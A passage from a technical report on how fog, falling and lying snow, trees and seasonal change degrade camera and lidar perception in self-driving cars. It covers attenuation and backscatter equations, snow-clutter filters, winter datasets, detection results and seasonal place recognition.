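
β = −ln(0.05) / MOR ≈ 3 / MOR

At an MOR of 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre, so a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps exp(−1.5), or 22%, of the contrast. In a picture with 256 brightness levels, an edge that would run from black to white in clear air spans about 57 levels at 50 metres and 13 at 100 metres. Software can restore the contrast, but this amplifies the camera's noise by the same factor.

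### What fog does to a laser pulse

A lidar's light crosses the fog twice, so the share that remains is exp(−2βR) for an object at distance R. In the example, the round trip to an object 50 metres away is 100 metres, which equals the MOR, so 5% of the signal remains. This assumes that fog weakens the laser as much as it weakens visible light.

| MOR | Camera contrast left at 50 m | Lidar signal left at 50 m | Camera contrast left at 100 m | Lidar signal left at 100 m |
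|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km (haze) | 97% | 94% | 94% | 89% |
| 1 km (fog begins) | 86% | 74% | 74% | 55% |
| 400 m (heavy fog) | 69% | 47% | 47% | 22% |
| 200 m | 47% | 22% | 22% | 5% |
| 100 m | 22% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |

The lidar columns look worse, but the two kinds of percentage don't measure the same harm. A strong echo can lose 95% and still clear the lidar's detection threshold. What shrinks is the maximum range. If a lidar can just detect some object at R₀ in clear air, fog reduces that distance to the R that solves

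R × exp(βR) = R₀

If R₀ is 200 metres, the range falls to about 97 metres at an MOR of 400 metres and to 48 metres at an MOR of 100 metres.

The other problem is backscatter, the laser light that droplets send straight back. Fog is a poor reflector, but some of it is very close to the sensor. Mohamed and Huang's simulator takes its constants from earlier lidar research, including a pulse of 20 nanoseconds. With those constants and an MOR of 100 metres, fog five metres away returns roughly 30 times as much light as a matt surface at 50 metres that reflects 20%. (Shorter pulses reduce the ratio, and a lidar's electronics can suppress some of the nearby echo.)

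When fog returns a stronger echo than the weakened one from an object, a lidar that reports only the strongest return places a point in mid-air, a few metres ahead of the car, and misses the object behind it. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset with graded fog, applies this rule to every beam. It moves the point closer if the fog's echo is stronger, and otherwise leaves the point in place and lowers only its intensity.

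In last-return mode, the lidar reports the latest echo that crosses its threshold. This helps in fog because the object lies behind most of the backscatter, but if the object's echo is below the threshold, the last return is also from fog. Even in clear air, when a beam clips the edge of a pedestrian and continues to a wall, the lidar reports only the wall. Recording several returns per beam keeps both echoes, but the software must then determine which one matters.

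### Laser wavelengths and radar

Changing the laser's wavelength does little to improve lidar's performance in fog. According to *FogDrive*, fog droplets measure about 1 to 40 micrometres, and at that size they strongly weaken both common lidar wavelengths, 905 and 1550 nanometres. The main advantage of 1550 nanometres is that eye-safety limits allow a more powerful beam, but extra power helps less in fog. By the range equation, ten times the power would roughly triple the range in clear air, but would extend it only from 48 to 72 metres at an MOR of 100 metres. The backscatter would also be ten times stronger.

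Many haze particles are smaller than the laser's wavelength, so they weaken infrared light less than visible light. The table therefore overstates haze's effect on lidar, though that effect is small anyway.

Car radar operates at 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of about four millimetres. This is at least a hundred times the size of a large fog droplet, so the waves pass through fog almost unhindered. *FogDrive* leaves its radar data unchanged for this reason. Radar can detect a vehicle that fog hides from the lidar, though at much lower resolution.

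Two fogs with the same MOR can affect a lidar differently. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) replaced the usual approximation for backscatter with values calculated from droplet sizes. Car detection accuracy fell by about 10% in a simulated dense advection fog, which forms when moist air moves over a colder surface. San Francisco gets advection fog from the sea in summer. Its winter fog forms inland on still, clear nights, so lidar test results from one season may not apply to the other.

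The same equations hold for dust, with different constants. The added light is brown instead of grey. Eagar and colleagues assume that 80% of a haboob's dust by mass is grains larger than 10 micrometres, and grains that large would weaken visible and infrared light about equally. Measurements of driving sensors in real haboobs are much harder to find than measurements in fog, so any estimate for Phoenix relies mainly on the equations.

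### Measurements in real fog

*Seeing Through Fog* (2020) provided a large shared set of camera, lidar and radar recordings from bad weather, with labelled objects. *SemanticSTF* (2023) added a benchmark for labelling individual lidar points in such conditions. Both contain the points a lidar reports after selecting among its echoes, so neither includes the discarded echoes.

Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, recorded the full signal instead. They parked one to three vehicles 10 to 20 metres from a specially built lidar and used a fog machine to blow patches of fog in between. They collected 7,527 frames, while the only earlier recordings of this kind, from 2025, had 13. They also recorded each scene without fog to find where the true echo should be, so they could check, for every beam aimed at a vehicle, whether that echo was among the strongest.

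| Vehicle echo left, compared with clear air | Beams with the true echo among the three strongest |
|---|---|
| 70% or more | 87.1% |
| 40 to 70% | 65.8% |
| below 40% | 34.9% |

In the densest fog, the true echo was the strongest return on only 11.6% of the beams. A lidar that reports only the strongest return from each beam would have missed most of a car parked less than 20 metres away.

The result is worse than the attenuation formula suggests. Uniform fog with an MOR of 100 metres would still leave about 41% of the echo from a car at 15 metres. Backscatter causes much of the problem, and a dense patch just in front of the self-driving car is a particularly bad case. Ikeda and colleagues ranked echoes by strength rather than order of arrival, so their figures don't show how well last-return mode would have performed. They also used artificial fog, one sensor and nearby vehicles, and have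 not yet published detection scores.

A detector can sometimes recognise a vehicle from a few points, so lost echoes don't necessarily mean missed cars. Fog was one of the two most harmful weather settings in the simulated NIST drives, but a November 2026 detector study found almost no loss in fog.

### Training on synthetic fog

Recordings in real fog are hard to collect, so researchers add artificial fog to clear recordings and keep the existing labels. Mohamed and Huang's software uses a neural network to estimate the distance of every pixel, then converts a chosen visibility into β and applies the camera equation. It sets A to the brightness of the sky, limited to a range found in more than 2,000 real foggy images. For lidar, it calculates the object's weakened echo and the fog's echo, and keeps the stronger.

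Mohamed and Huang tested how fog affects camera-based detection, using 270,000 Waymo images. A detector trained and tested on clear images reached an mAP of about 33.5, compared with 31.9 for one trained and tested on images with synthetic fog that limited visibility to 150 metres. Fog of that density therefore lowered mAP by only about 5% in relative terms when the detector had been trained on it.

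On 1,140 real foggy images from *Seeing Through Fog*, the detector trained on clear images scored 6.5. Training on synthetic fog did not help, scoring 6.3 with a single fog density and 5.9 with a mixture of densities. The real images also came from a different part of the world and a different camera. The drop from 33.5 to 6.5 is far too large for fog alone to explain, and there was no clear-weather test with the same camera to separate the causes.

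Training on a small set of real fog images, roughly 800, helped far more, bringing the score on the held-out images to 25.5. When the network had already been trained on synthetic fog, the score was lower, between 23.6 and 24.9, at the standard learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of examples changes the network. At ten times that rate, the scores rose to between 25.7 and 26.7.

The paper's headline gain of 1.17 points comes from an older synthetic dataset, *Multifog KITTI*. The best gain from Mohamed and Huang's own Waymo fog was 0.57 points. Both were measured against a baseline trained at the standard learning rate, so part of the improvement may come from the learning rate rather than the synthetic fog. With only about 170 test images, differences this small are weak evidence.

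Fog that looked more realistic didn't improve detection. In 440 comparisons, people preferred the new fog to the older dataset's 93% of the time. When both methods used the same distance estimates, the older fog produced a slightly higher detection score, a difference within the variation between training runs.

Lidar simulation has a better record. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021) reported in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* that training with their simulated fog significantly improved detection in real fog from the *Seeing Through Fog* dataset. Mohamed and Huang use the same lidar method, but their real-fog tests used only camera images, so their disappointing result doesn't contradict this finding.

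Both simulators spread the fog evenly, while real fog often drifts in patches. They also leave everything else as it was on a clear day, including the busy traffic, although fog tends to keep people off the streets. To address the patchiness, Ikeda and colleagues simulated 12,000 frames in which a plume of fog drifts between the lidar and the vehicles, and light can bounce between droplets more than once. They intend these frames for training networks that will then be tested on the real fog from the car park, but they have not yet published the scores.

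## Estimating the effect of falling and lying snow

Falling and lying snow need separate estimates because a city can have a lot of one and little of the other. Falling snow puts flakes between the sensors and the scene for a few hours. Lying snow can remain for weeks. It leaves the air clear but covers lane markings, kerbs and parked cars, and ploughs pile it into banks that were not there when the map was made.

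### Counting snowfall hours and snow-cover days

The hourly airport reports used to count fog also show which hours had snowfall, under the code SN. A minus sign before the code means light snow and a plus sign means heavy. US observers grade snow by visibility: light means more than half a mile (800 metres), heavy means a quarter of a mile (400 metres) or less, and moderate lies between. Hours coded BLSN, for blowing snow, are also worth adding because wind can lift snow off the ground under a clear sky.

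Lying snow needs a different record, such as the snow depth column (SNWD) in NOAA's Global Historical Climatology Network, a free archive of daily station readings that lists new snow separately (SNOW). Snow-cover days are those with a depth of at least 2.5 cm, counted for each month over ten or more winters. Some stations don't measure depth, so a blank reading doesn't mean zero. Where no station measures depth, NOAA's daily satellite-based maps of snow in the Northern Hemisphere are a coarser substitute.

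In a city with 175 hours of snowfall and 55 snow-cover days a year, snow falls for 2% of the year and lies on the ground for 15%. Neither figure gives how long snow covers the roads. Stations measure depth on undisturbed ground, while ploughs and salt clear main roads within hours, and roadside banks outlast the snow on the grass. Adding the delay before ploughing to the hours of snowfall gives a rough estimate of how long a road is covered. If 15 storms a year each leave side streets white for another 24 hours, that adds 360 hours, about twice the hours of snowfall.

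### Snowflakes in a lidar scan

A snowflake several millimetres wide can produce a point in a lidar scan, while a single fog droplet is too small to. Most of these points appear close to the car because a flake's echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, compared with the square for a wall. The beam widens as it travels, so a flake farther away fills a smaller share of it. Between 5 and 20 metres, a flake's echo weakens 256-fold and a wall's 16-fold.

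Yan and Bengtsson (2026), in *IDSOR*, simulated rain and snow at several rates and fitted a curve to the distances of the resulting points. The curve peaks at 2.7 metres and puts 93% of the points within 11 metres, close to what Linnhoff and colleagues measured in real snow.

The amount of clutter from snowflakes varies widely between scans. Yang and Bos (2026) estimated it for two sets of winter recordings in *Beyond the Snowflakes*. In Michigan's Upper Peninsula, flakes made up between 0.7% and 28% of the points in a scan, with an average of 9%. In Waterloo, Ontario, the average was 6.7%.

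Snow also weakens the echoes from objects behind it, though less than one might expect from the clutter. If snow dims the beam as much as fog does at the same visibility, an object 50 metres away still returns nearly half the signal it would in clear air when visibility falls to the threshold for heavy snow.

### Filters and what they delete by mistake

Snowflakes produce isolated points and solid surfaces produce dense patches, so the simplest filter deletes every point with too few neighbours within a fixed radius. This fails at long range because the points on a surface are further apart. With 0.2° between measurements, neighbouring points on a wall are 3.5 cm apart at 10 metres and 17 cm apart at 50 metres, so a filter with a radius that suits the near wall deletes the far one. DROR, a common filter, therefore widens the radius with distance. Another, DSOR, calculates each point's average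 distance to its nearest neighbours and deletes the point if that average is unusually large for the point's distance from the sensor.

Other filters identify snowflakes by their weak echoes. *Generalizing Unsupervised Lidar Odometry Model from Normal to Snowy Weather Conditions* (2025) describes deleting every point below 1% of the maximum intensity, which removed all but a few scattered flakes. However, dark or distant objects also return weak echoes. Park and Shim (2026), in *LIORNet*, add that such thresholds depend on the sensor and the surroundings. Their method trains a neural network on labels generated automatically from intensity, reflectivity, edges and point density, so nobody has to mark snowflakes by hand.

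Yan and Bengtsson combine spacing and intensity in one rule. Their filter keeps a point if

d < s × (μ + aσ) × (1 − α × h)

where d is the point's average distance to its nearest neighbours, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of d over the whole scan. The term h is close to 1 for weak echoes and 0 for the strongest. The weight α is high at distances where snow points are common and falls towards zero farther out, while s and a are settings. A weak echo three metres from the car therefore needs close neighbours to survive, but an equally weak one at 60 metres gets more benefit of the doubt.

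They compared four filters on a sequence of 170,882 labelled points recorded in Michigan. The table restates their scores as counts.

| Filter | Snow points deleted, out of 100 | Real points deleted along with them |
|---|---|---|
| DROR | 87 | 13 |
| DSOR | 93 | 19 |
| DDIOR (spacing and intensity, older) | 97 | 109 |
| IDSOR (spacing and intensity, new) | 93 | 9 |

DDIOR may have performed poorly partly because Yan and Bengtsson used the settings its inventors recommend, whereas they tuned the other filters for the test.

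When a filter removes real points, the objects they belong to matter more than the number lost. Losing 19 points matters little for a wall, but a distant pedestrian may have only a handful. In a scan of a Swedish railway crossing with simulated rain, DSOR and DROR both kept the car and the three pedestrians but erased details of the rails. DSOR also removed the signal towers completely. On a road, signposts and other thin objects would probably be the most likely to disappear.

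Filtering doesn't always help the detector that follows, either. Yang and Bos found that it raised average precision (AP, the single-class version of mAP) for cars by 6.72% in the Michigan recordings but hardly at all in those from Waterloo. The Michigan recordings had heavier clutter, and their detectors had trained only on clear-weather German data, whereas the Waterloo detectors had trained on local winter scans.

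### Camera streaks and blocked sensors

In a camera image, a snowflake can look like a bright spot, a streak or part of a general haze, depending on its size and distance, the lighting and the exposure time (Muglikar, Messikommer and colleagues, 2025, *Event-Based De-Snowing for Autonomous Driving*). A car driving at 50 km/h moves 14 cm during a 10-millisecond exposure. In that time, a flake five metres ahead and one metre to the side shifts by about 0.3°, or six pixels for a camera with 20 pixels per degree. A flake 20 metres ahead and the same distance to the side shifts by less than half a pixel. Longer exposures at night lengthen the streaks.

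Software that removes flakes from a single picture must estimate what was behind them. Muglikar and colleagues reduce this guesswork with an event camera, in which each pixel records changes in brightness within microseconds. As a flake moves away from a pixel, the size of the change shows how much darker the background is than the flake. Their reconstructed pictures were 3 decibels better than those of other methods, with about half the squared error. The comparison used snow filmed separately and pasted over clear driving video, because no one can film the same moment with and without snow.

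*Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020) notes that snow sometimes sticks to the sensor itself. A camera lens is small, so one wet flake on its cover can blur much of the picture. A spinning lidar sends its beams through different parts of its window, so a patch of snow on the window blocks the same wedge of every scan. Filters can't restore the missing data, so the car needs heaters, wipers or air jets to clear the snow. It may also need them after the storm, when traffic throws up slush.

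### What the winter datasets contain

| Dataset | Place and time | Recordings | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions (CADC) | Waterloo, Ontario; three days in March 2018 and February 2019 | 75 sequences over more than 20 km, camera and lidar | boxes around objects in 7,000 lidar frames |
| Winter Adverse Driving Dataset (WADS) | Michigan's Upper Peninsula; several winters | 1,828 labelled lidar scans | a class for every point, including falling and lying snow |
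| Boreas | one Toronto route, several seasons | 44 drives, 350 km, camera, lidar and radar | the car's exact position |
| Boreas Road Trip | nine routes; December 2024 to September 2025 | 60 drives, 643 km, camera, lidar and radar | the car's exact position |

WADS is the usual test for snow filters because every point is labeled. *LiSnowNet* (2022), which introduces a snow-removing neural network, used WADS and 32,754 scans from CADC. For cameras, *ACDC* (2021) provides 4,006 images, a quarter of them taken in snow, with a class label for every pixel.

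CADC has thousands of frames, but they come from only three days, so they cover very few kinds of snow. If none of those days had wet snow at 1 °C, a good score on CADC is little evidence that a system will perform well in it.

Lane labels for snow-covered roads are even scarcer. According to *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the first lane dataset to include them was SnowyLane, which is synthetic.

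### Car detection in simulated and real snow

Because there were so few recordings, researchers first studied snow by simulating it. Hahner and colleagues, who had already built a fog simulator, introduced one for snow in 2022. Simulators of this type add flakes of realistic size and density to a clear scan, then trace each beam to determine whether its point stays the same, becomes weaker or is replaced by a point from a flake. Detection scores typically fall steadily as the simulated snow gets heavier. But these simulators don't add snow to the roads and cars, which turned out to be a serious omission.

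Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025) made the cleanest measurement on real snow in *How Hard is Snow?*. They matched 74 snowy CADC sequences with clear-weather recordings that the same car had made in the same period, mostly on the same roads. For 21 sequences without a close match, they used recordings from similar places, such as another car park. They trained lidar car detectors on each kind of data and tested them on both, scoring them by average precision (AP) with the 70% overlap rule from Waymo's benchmark.

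| Training data | Score in clear weather | Score in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 73.5 | 64.2 |
| Snow | 69.2 | 67.4 |
| Snow, filtered with DROR | 66.8 | 63.0 |
| Snow, filtered with LiSnowNet | 68.8 | 64.9 |

The clear-trained detector scored 9.3 points lower in snow than in clear weather, a relative drop of 13%. The oracle, trained on snow, scored 67.4 in snow, so the domain gap accounts for only 3.2 points of the drop. The other six points remain even after training on snow, because the snow test is harder. Both the clear and snow sets come from the Canadian winter, so the drop doesn't include the effect of other seasonal differences, such as bare trees.

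Filtering the training data lowered scores. In snow, this could be partly because the test scans still contained flakes. But scores also fell slightly in clear weather, where the scans had no flakes, so the filters had probably removed useful data as well.

*ReaLiTy and LADS* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger loss. A car detector trained on clear scans from KITTI, a German dataset, scored 6.8 on real snowy scans from CADC, while one trained on CADC scored 47.9. Adding simulated snow to the German scans raised the score to 28.4. Mixing those scans half and half with CADC scans raised it to 39.5, compared with 32.6 when the German scans in the mix were clear. Results for pedestrians and trucks followed the same pattern.

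Simulated snow is clearly useful here, but the 41-point gap also reflects changes in the lidar, the country and the cars. Tang and colleagues kept the car and its sensors the same and found a gap of about three points. Their detector and scoring differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a difference in scoring would hardly explain such a large discrepancy. The simulator also recovered 21.6 points, which seems more than snow alone is likely to have removed, perhaps because it adjusts intensity as well as adding flakes. Some of its benefit may come from making German scans resemble those of a different sensor.

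Yang and Bos then sorted WADS and CADC frames by the number of snow points and ran five car detectors on each group. Oddly, detection improved in both datasets as the snow got heavier.

Removing the snowflakes from the Michigan scans raised the scores at every level of snowfall, and scores still rose with heavier snow, so the flakes themselves did not help. Instead, each car returned more points in frames with heavier snow, and the number of points was the best or joint-best predictor of whether a detector found the car. Distance does not explain the trend, because the Michigan cars were no closer in heavy snow.

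Yang and Bos think the cause is snow lying on the cars. Smooth paint acts partly like a mirror and reflects a slanting laser beam away from the sensor, while snow scatters light in all directions, including back to the sensor. A layer of snow also makes the car bigger. In a separate comparison of clean and snow-covered vehicles, they found both effects.

This doesn't contradict Tang and colleagues, because they compared snow with clear weather, whereas Yang and Bos compared light snow with heavy snow. But it undermines any estimate that uses snowfall rate as a measure of difficulty. Yang and Bos tested only cars. Pedestrians don't stand still long enough to collect a thick layer of snow, so falling snow may well hinder their detection more than it helps.

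### White ground and changed reflectance

Fresh snow reflects 80 to 90% of visible light, compared with roughly 10% for asphalt, and a camera's automatic exposure adjusts to the average brightness of the scene. If snow raises the average reflectance in view from 15% to 60%, the camera cuts its exposure to a quarter. A dark coat that would have registered at 40 on a scale of 0 to 255 then registers at 10, before any brightening in later processing. The original, longer exposure would preserve detail in the coat but could saturate the snow around it.

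Scale AI's *open source dataset for wintry conditions*, an announcement from the data-labelling company that helped publish CADC, says that lying snow also lowers colour contrast and makes trees, parked cars and pedestrians harder to recognise. A person in black, however, can stand out better against snow than against wet asphalt.

Fresh snow reflects most of the infrared light from a 905-nanometre lidar but very little from a 1550-nanometre one, because ice strongly absorbs the longer wavelength. A surface that reflects 5% of the light instead of 80% returns one-sixteenth of the signal, so in clear air the lidar can detect it only a quarter as far away. Lidar normally distinguishes lane paint from asphalt by the intensity of the reflected light, but snow that covers both removes this difference at either wavelength.

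### Snowbanks and outdated maps

Lying snow causes an appearance shift at first and can later cause a geometric one. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a car that recognised everything perfectly could still drive as it did in summer. If it could, as with a dusting on the kerb, only the appearance has changed. A snowbank that takes a metre off the lane is a geometric shift, because even this car would have to move over. When drivers follow the tyre tracks of the car in front instead of the hidden lane markings, the shift is also behavioural.

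Snowbanks can also cause errors in a car's estimate of its position, because many systems align each lidar scan with a stored map, and the map may show flat ground where a bank now stands. In *Boreas Road Trip*, Lisus, Papais and colleagues (2026) noticed this when their method did worse than expected on a suburban route, and traced the problem to drives after a major snowstorm.

| Conditions when mapped | Conditions when driven | Sideways error | Height error |
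|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 1.4 cm | 3.0 cm |
| Clear | Snowbanks | 2.5 cm | 18.9 cm |
| Snowbanks | Snowbanks | 2.1 cm | 5.6 cm |
| Snowbanks | Clear | 2.2 cm | 17.1 cm |

The height error grew sixfold with an outdated map, but the sideways error, which determines whether the car stays in its lane, grew by only about a centimetre. Buildings and other fixed objects probably kept the sideways position steady, at least on this route. A map made in winter removes most of the height error, but the error returns in spring when the snow melts, so a city with regular snowbanks may need two maps.

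Self-driving cars could have more trouble in places with fewer buildings and more snow. *FoMo* (2026), a year of recordings from a northern forest, includes roadside snowbanks more than three metres high. It also cites an earlier field test in which a lidar system could lose track of its position after a snowstorm because the snow level had changed suddenly.

### Finding lanes from roadside posts

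*SnowyLane* (Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues, 2025) finds lanes using roadside posts, which stay visible when snow completely hides the lane markings. German rural roads have these one-metre-tall posts along both edges. The posts stand half a metre outside the edge marking, and each lane on this type of road is 3.5 metres wide, so a car that locates the posts can work out where the markings are.

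Their method first detects the posts with a camera or lidar. It then joins each pair of neighbouring posts on the same side with a smooth curve:

B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²tP₁ + 3(1 − t)t²P₂ + t³P₃

P₀ and P₃ are the two posts, and t runs from 0 at the first to 1 at the second. P₁ and P₂ set the bend. Each lies about a third of the way along, in the direction of the road at the nearer post. Shifting the curve half a metre inwards gives the edge marking, and shifting that by 3.5 metres gives the centre line. The number of lanes follows from the distance between the left and right posts:

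lanes = (distance − 1) / 3.5

Posts eight metres apart indicate two lanes. The method extends the curve no more than ten metres beyond the last detected post, because longer extensions caused large errors.

For training and testing, Gamerdinger and colleagues built the SnowyLane dataset in the CARLA simulator. It has 80,000 frames from a camera and a 32-beam lidar, with 20,000 in summer and 20,000 at each of three snow levels. The markings are still visible at the lowest level, tyre tracks run through partial cover at the middle level, and the road is entirely white at the highest. Half the frames at each level have posts.

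The table gives results for the white road with posts. Accuracy is the share of lane points within 10 cm of their true position in three dimensions. The safety score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for the car's speed, the detection range and sideways errors.

| Method | Trained on summer: accuracy, safety | Trained on snow: accuracy, safety |
|---|---|---|
| SCNN, a camera lane detector | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.28, 0.98 |
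| UFLD, a camera lane detector | 0.14, 0.94 | 0.14, 0.66 |
| Posts found by camera (YOLOv5) | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.74, 0.96 |
| Posts found by lidar (PV-RCNN) | 0.74, 0.90 | 0.74, 0.91 |

The last two rows are an unusually pure example of appearance shift, because the posts' position and shape did not change. A camera detector trained to find white posts against green fields missed them against snow-covered ones, while the lidar detector needed no winter training.

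Falling snow widened the difference between the camera and lidar methods. At the middle level of snow cover, adding simulated flakes cut the camera method's accuracy from 0.59 to 0.12, even with flakes in the training data. The lidar method's accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.57.

The post methods' advantage over ordinary lane detectors is less certain. After winter training, SCNN's safety score was slightly higher than that of either post method, partly because it detects lanes farther ahead. Oddly, its three-dimensional accuracy was only 0.06 in light snow, with the markings in plain view, but 0.28 on the white road. That looks more like a problem with converting image positions into distances than a failure to detect lanes, since SCNN placed 92% of lane points correctly in the image in light snow and 75% on the white road.

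A camera-based detector can find 75% of the points on lane markings hidden by snow because the simulated roads always have two lanes of the same width. It can learn this layout and infer the markings from the edges of the road. Gamerdinger and colleagues offer this explanation for UFLD, which kept a safety score of 0.94 on snow-covered roads after training only on summer ones. The inferred markings would be wrong on a real road with a turning lane or a bus stop.

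The post method depends on a fixed layout too. City streets rarely have posts, and other countries space and place theirs differently. A ploughed snowbank one metre high also hides a one-metre post, so the method could fail in the snowiest places, where drivers need it most.

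## Trees, seasons and building materials

Trees and buildings appear year-round in almost every frame a car records in a city. Trees change with the seasons in some regions and hardly at all in others, while buildings look much the same in every season but differ from city to city. Satellite images are the best source of information on trees, and street-level photographs are the best source on buildings.

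### Measuring a region's greenery

Green leaves absorb most red light and reflect much of the near-infrared light just beyond it. The most common greenness index, NDVI (normalised difference vegetation index), uses this contrast:

NDVI = (NIR − red) / (NIR + red)

The normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI) is (NIR − red) / (NIR + red), where NIR and red are the shares of near-infrared and red light that a surface reflects. A dense tree crown that reflects 45% of the near-infrared and 5% of the red has an NDVI of 0.8. Asphalt, which reflects 12% and 10%, has an NDVI of 0.09.

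Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites measure both bands about every five days at a resolution of ten metres, and the images are free. They give the leaf-on and leaf-off dates for a route as follows:

1. Select the pixels within about 20 metres of the road.
2. Discard dates with cloud or snow, since both lower the index.
3. Average the index for each remaining date, over three or more years.
4. Take the leaf-on date as the day when the index has risen halfway from its winter low to its summer high, and the leaf-off date as the day when it has fallen halfway back.

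If the index has a low of 0.15 and a high of 0.45, the halfway point is 0.30. An index that rises from 0.24 on 1 May to 0.36 on 11 May reaches that point on about 6 May, which is taken as the leaf-on date.

The index can put the leaf-off date too early because leaves lose their green before they drop. A lidar may still get echoes from full crowns a week or two after the index has fallen. Lawns turn green earlier than trees, so the index can also rise before the trees leaf out. Each pixel mixes crowns with roofs and asphalt, so the seasonal change in the index is more informative than its level.

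The street panoramas that Li and colleagues used to map sun glare work well for checking whether branches hang low enough to hide a sign, which satellite images don't show. A segmentation network can measure how much of each picture the trees fill, but someone also has to record the month the picture was taken.

### What leaves do to light and laser pulses

The near-infrared brightness of leaves, which satellites measure, also affects lidar. A leaf reflects nearly half of a 905-nanometre pulse, about as much as a pale concrete wall, though the leaf looks dark to a camera. At 1550 nanometres, water in the leaf absorbs more of the light, and the leaf reflects roughly a quarter. A network could use the intensity of the reflected pulse to tell a hedge from a dark car, but Sanchez and colleagues found that intensity is unreliable when the lidar changes.

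A crown thins out a set of laser beams much as fog does. The share that passes through without hitting a leaf is roughly

share = exp(−G × u × L)

where u is the leaf area in each cubic metre of crown, L is the depth of the crown, and G, about 0.5, allows for leaves that don't face the beam. With one square metre of leaf per cubic metre, a crown four metres deep lets 14% of the beams through. If the bare twigs have a tenth of that area, 82% get through in winter, and the wall behind the tree appears in the scan.

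Many lidar beams hit a leaf only partly. A typical beam is about 15 cm wide at 50 metres, so a leaf might block 40% of it while the rest continues to a wall three metres behind. If the leaf reflects 45% of the light that hits it and the wall 30%, the leaf's echo is only about 12% stronger. A slight breeze can make the wall's echo the stronger one, and a lidar that reports only the strongest return then moves the point by three metres between scans. Recording several returns avoids this only if the echoes are far enough apart. A five-nanosecond pulse merges echoes from surfaces less than about 75 cm apart, so the lidar often can't separate the leaves within a crown.

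Leaves probably cause cameras the most trouble by hiding things. If a branch hides a stop sign until the car is 20 metres away, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour can't stop in time, since the NIST simulations put its stopping distance at 25.55 metres. A shrub at a crossing can hide a child in the same way. The sign may be in full view in March, before the leaves grow, so a test drive then would miss the problem.

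Leaves also break sunlight into small patches. Each gap in a tree's crown projects a blurred image of the sun onto the road. When the gaps are ten metres up and the sun is 60° above the horizon, the patches are about 11 cm wide, close to the width of a painted lane line. Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026), in *One year in a forest*, note that light under summer canopies can change too rapidly for a camera's automatic exposure to handle, leaving parts of the picture too bright or too dark.

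Trees make satellite positioning less accurate. The robot that recorded *FoMo* in a Quebec forest had position errors of centimetres on open forest roads and tens of centimetres under the canopy, even with corrections from a fixed base station. Tall buildings cause errors of similar size. *Boreas* (Burnett, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) reports errors that are typically below 5 cm but reach 20 to 40 cm between high-rises. A car on a leafy suburban street may therefore depend on its camera or lidar map about as much as one downtown.

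### Evergreen, deciduous and desert streets

Singapore's greenness index stays nearly flat all year. Its street trees keep full crowns, and hedges line many roads, so cars there drive through patchy light in every month. Training data collected only in Singapore therefore contains almost no bare trees.

Boston's street trees are in leaf from roughly early May to early November. Training data recorded there between June and September therefore omit the leafless half of the year. The trees gain or lose their leaves within a few weeks, so a system can encounter the change quite suddenly.

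In Phoenix the index is low, and it follows rain more closely than temperature. Many yards have gravel instead of lawns. Palo verde trees have green bark, so they stay green even after dropping their leaves. A saguaro cactus can have a trunk about as wide as a person, so it is an obvious object to include in a pedestrian test. Detectors might confuse the two, but that is a guess until someone tests it.

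Summer is the easier season to start in when moving self-driving cars from Singapore to Boston, because the trees are in leaf and the sun reaches similar heights to Singapore's. By January, many trees are bare and the sun is lower, so a drop in performance since July can't be attributed to either change alone.

### A bush mistaken for a vehicle

One published error involves exactly this sort of regional planting. Jaritz and colleagues show a street scene from Singapore in which two of their three models labelled a bush as a vehicle. All three had trained on 15,695 labelled frames from the USA. They differed in what they had learned from Singapore:

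| Singapore frames used in training | Label given to the bush |
|---|---|
| 2,884 with labels | vehicle |
| Only frames without labels | vehicle |
| 2,884 with labels and 6,781 without | vegetation |

Both models that made the mistake had already trained on some data from Singapore, so it wasn't simply the result of training on American streets.

The third model learned from the unlabelled frames by comparing the predictions of a camera network and a lidar network, which classified the same points. Each network also had a second output trained to match the other's prediction. If the lidar network's prediction for a car-sized lump was uncertain but the camera network classified it as leaves, the lidar network could learn from the camera network, and vice versa. After this first round, the networks labelled the unlabelled frames. Jaritz and colleagues added the confident labels to the training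 data and retrained both networks from scratch.

A bush could plausibly pass for a car, since a clipped hedge can be about as high and as long as one and stands by the kerb, where cars park. But Jaritz and colleagues chose this single bush to illustrate their method, which beat the best alternative by at most 2.2 points of mIoU in any of their tests of this kind. The example suggests a way to fix such errors, but gives little evidence of how common they are or whether tropical plants cause more of them.

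### Cameras on the same route through the year

Driving the same route in different seasons is the best available way to isolate the effects of season, because the road layout stays fixed. Most such tests measure localization, the car's ability to work out where it is on a stored map, rather than its ability to detect pedestrians.

The Nordland recordings are an extreme case. They show a Norwegian railway line of more than 700 km in all four seasons, filmed from a train. Because the rails keep the camera on the same path, the viewpoint barely changes. In the usual test, software receives an image from one season and must find the same place among the images from another. The score, Recall@1, is the share of images for which the software's first choice is right.

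Ismagilov, Majeed and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Multi-Condition Representation Modeling via Matrix Factorization for Visual Place Recognition*, give the scores for three networks with a map made in summer:

| Network | Autumn | Spring | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetVLAD | 69.1% | 42.9% | 18.2% |
| EigenPlaces | 94.3% | 82.6% | 59.3% |
| MixVPR | 95.8% | 91.6% | 78.4% |

NetVLAD dates from 2016, and the other two are much newer. Winter in northern Norway means snow, so autumn is the better guide to what leaves alone do, and there the newer networks miss only about one place in twenty. Progress has been just as clear elsewhere. *Region Matters* (2026) lists Nordland scores that rise from 6.4% for NetVLAD to 83.8% for a recent network called FoL. (NetVLAD's two very different scores show how much depends on the details of the test, so figures from the two papers shouldn't be mixed.)

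A map can also store several seasons. Each network turns an image into a descriptor, a long list of numbers that summarises it. Ismagilov and colleagues collect a place's descriptors from different seasons as the columns of a matrix D. For a new image with descriptor q, they find the mixture x of those columns that comes closest to it, and measure what is left over:

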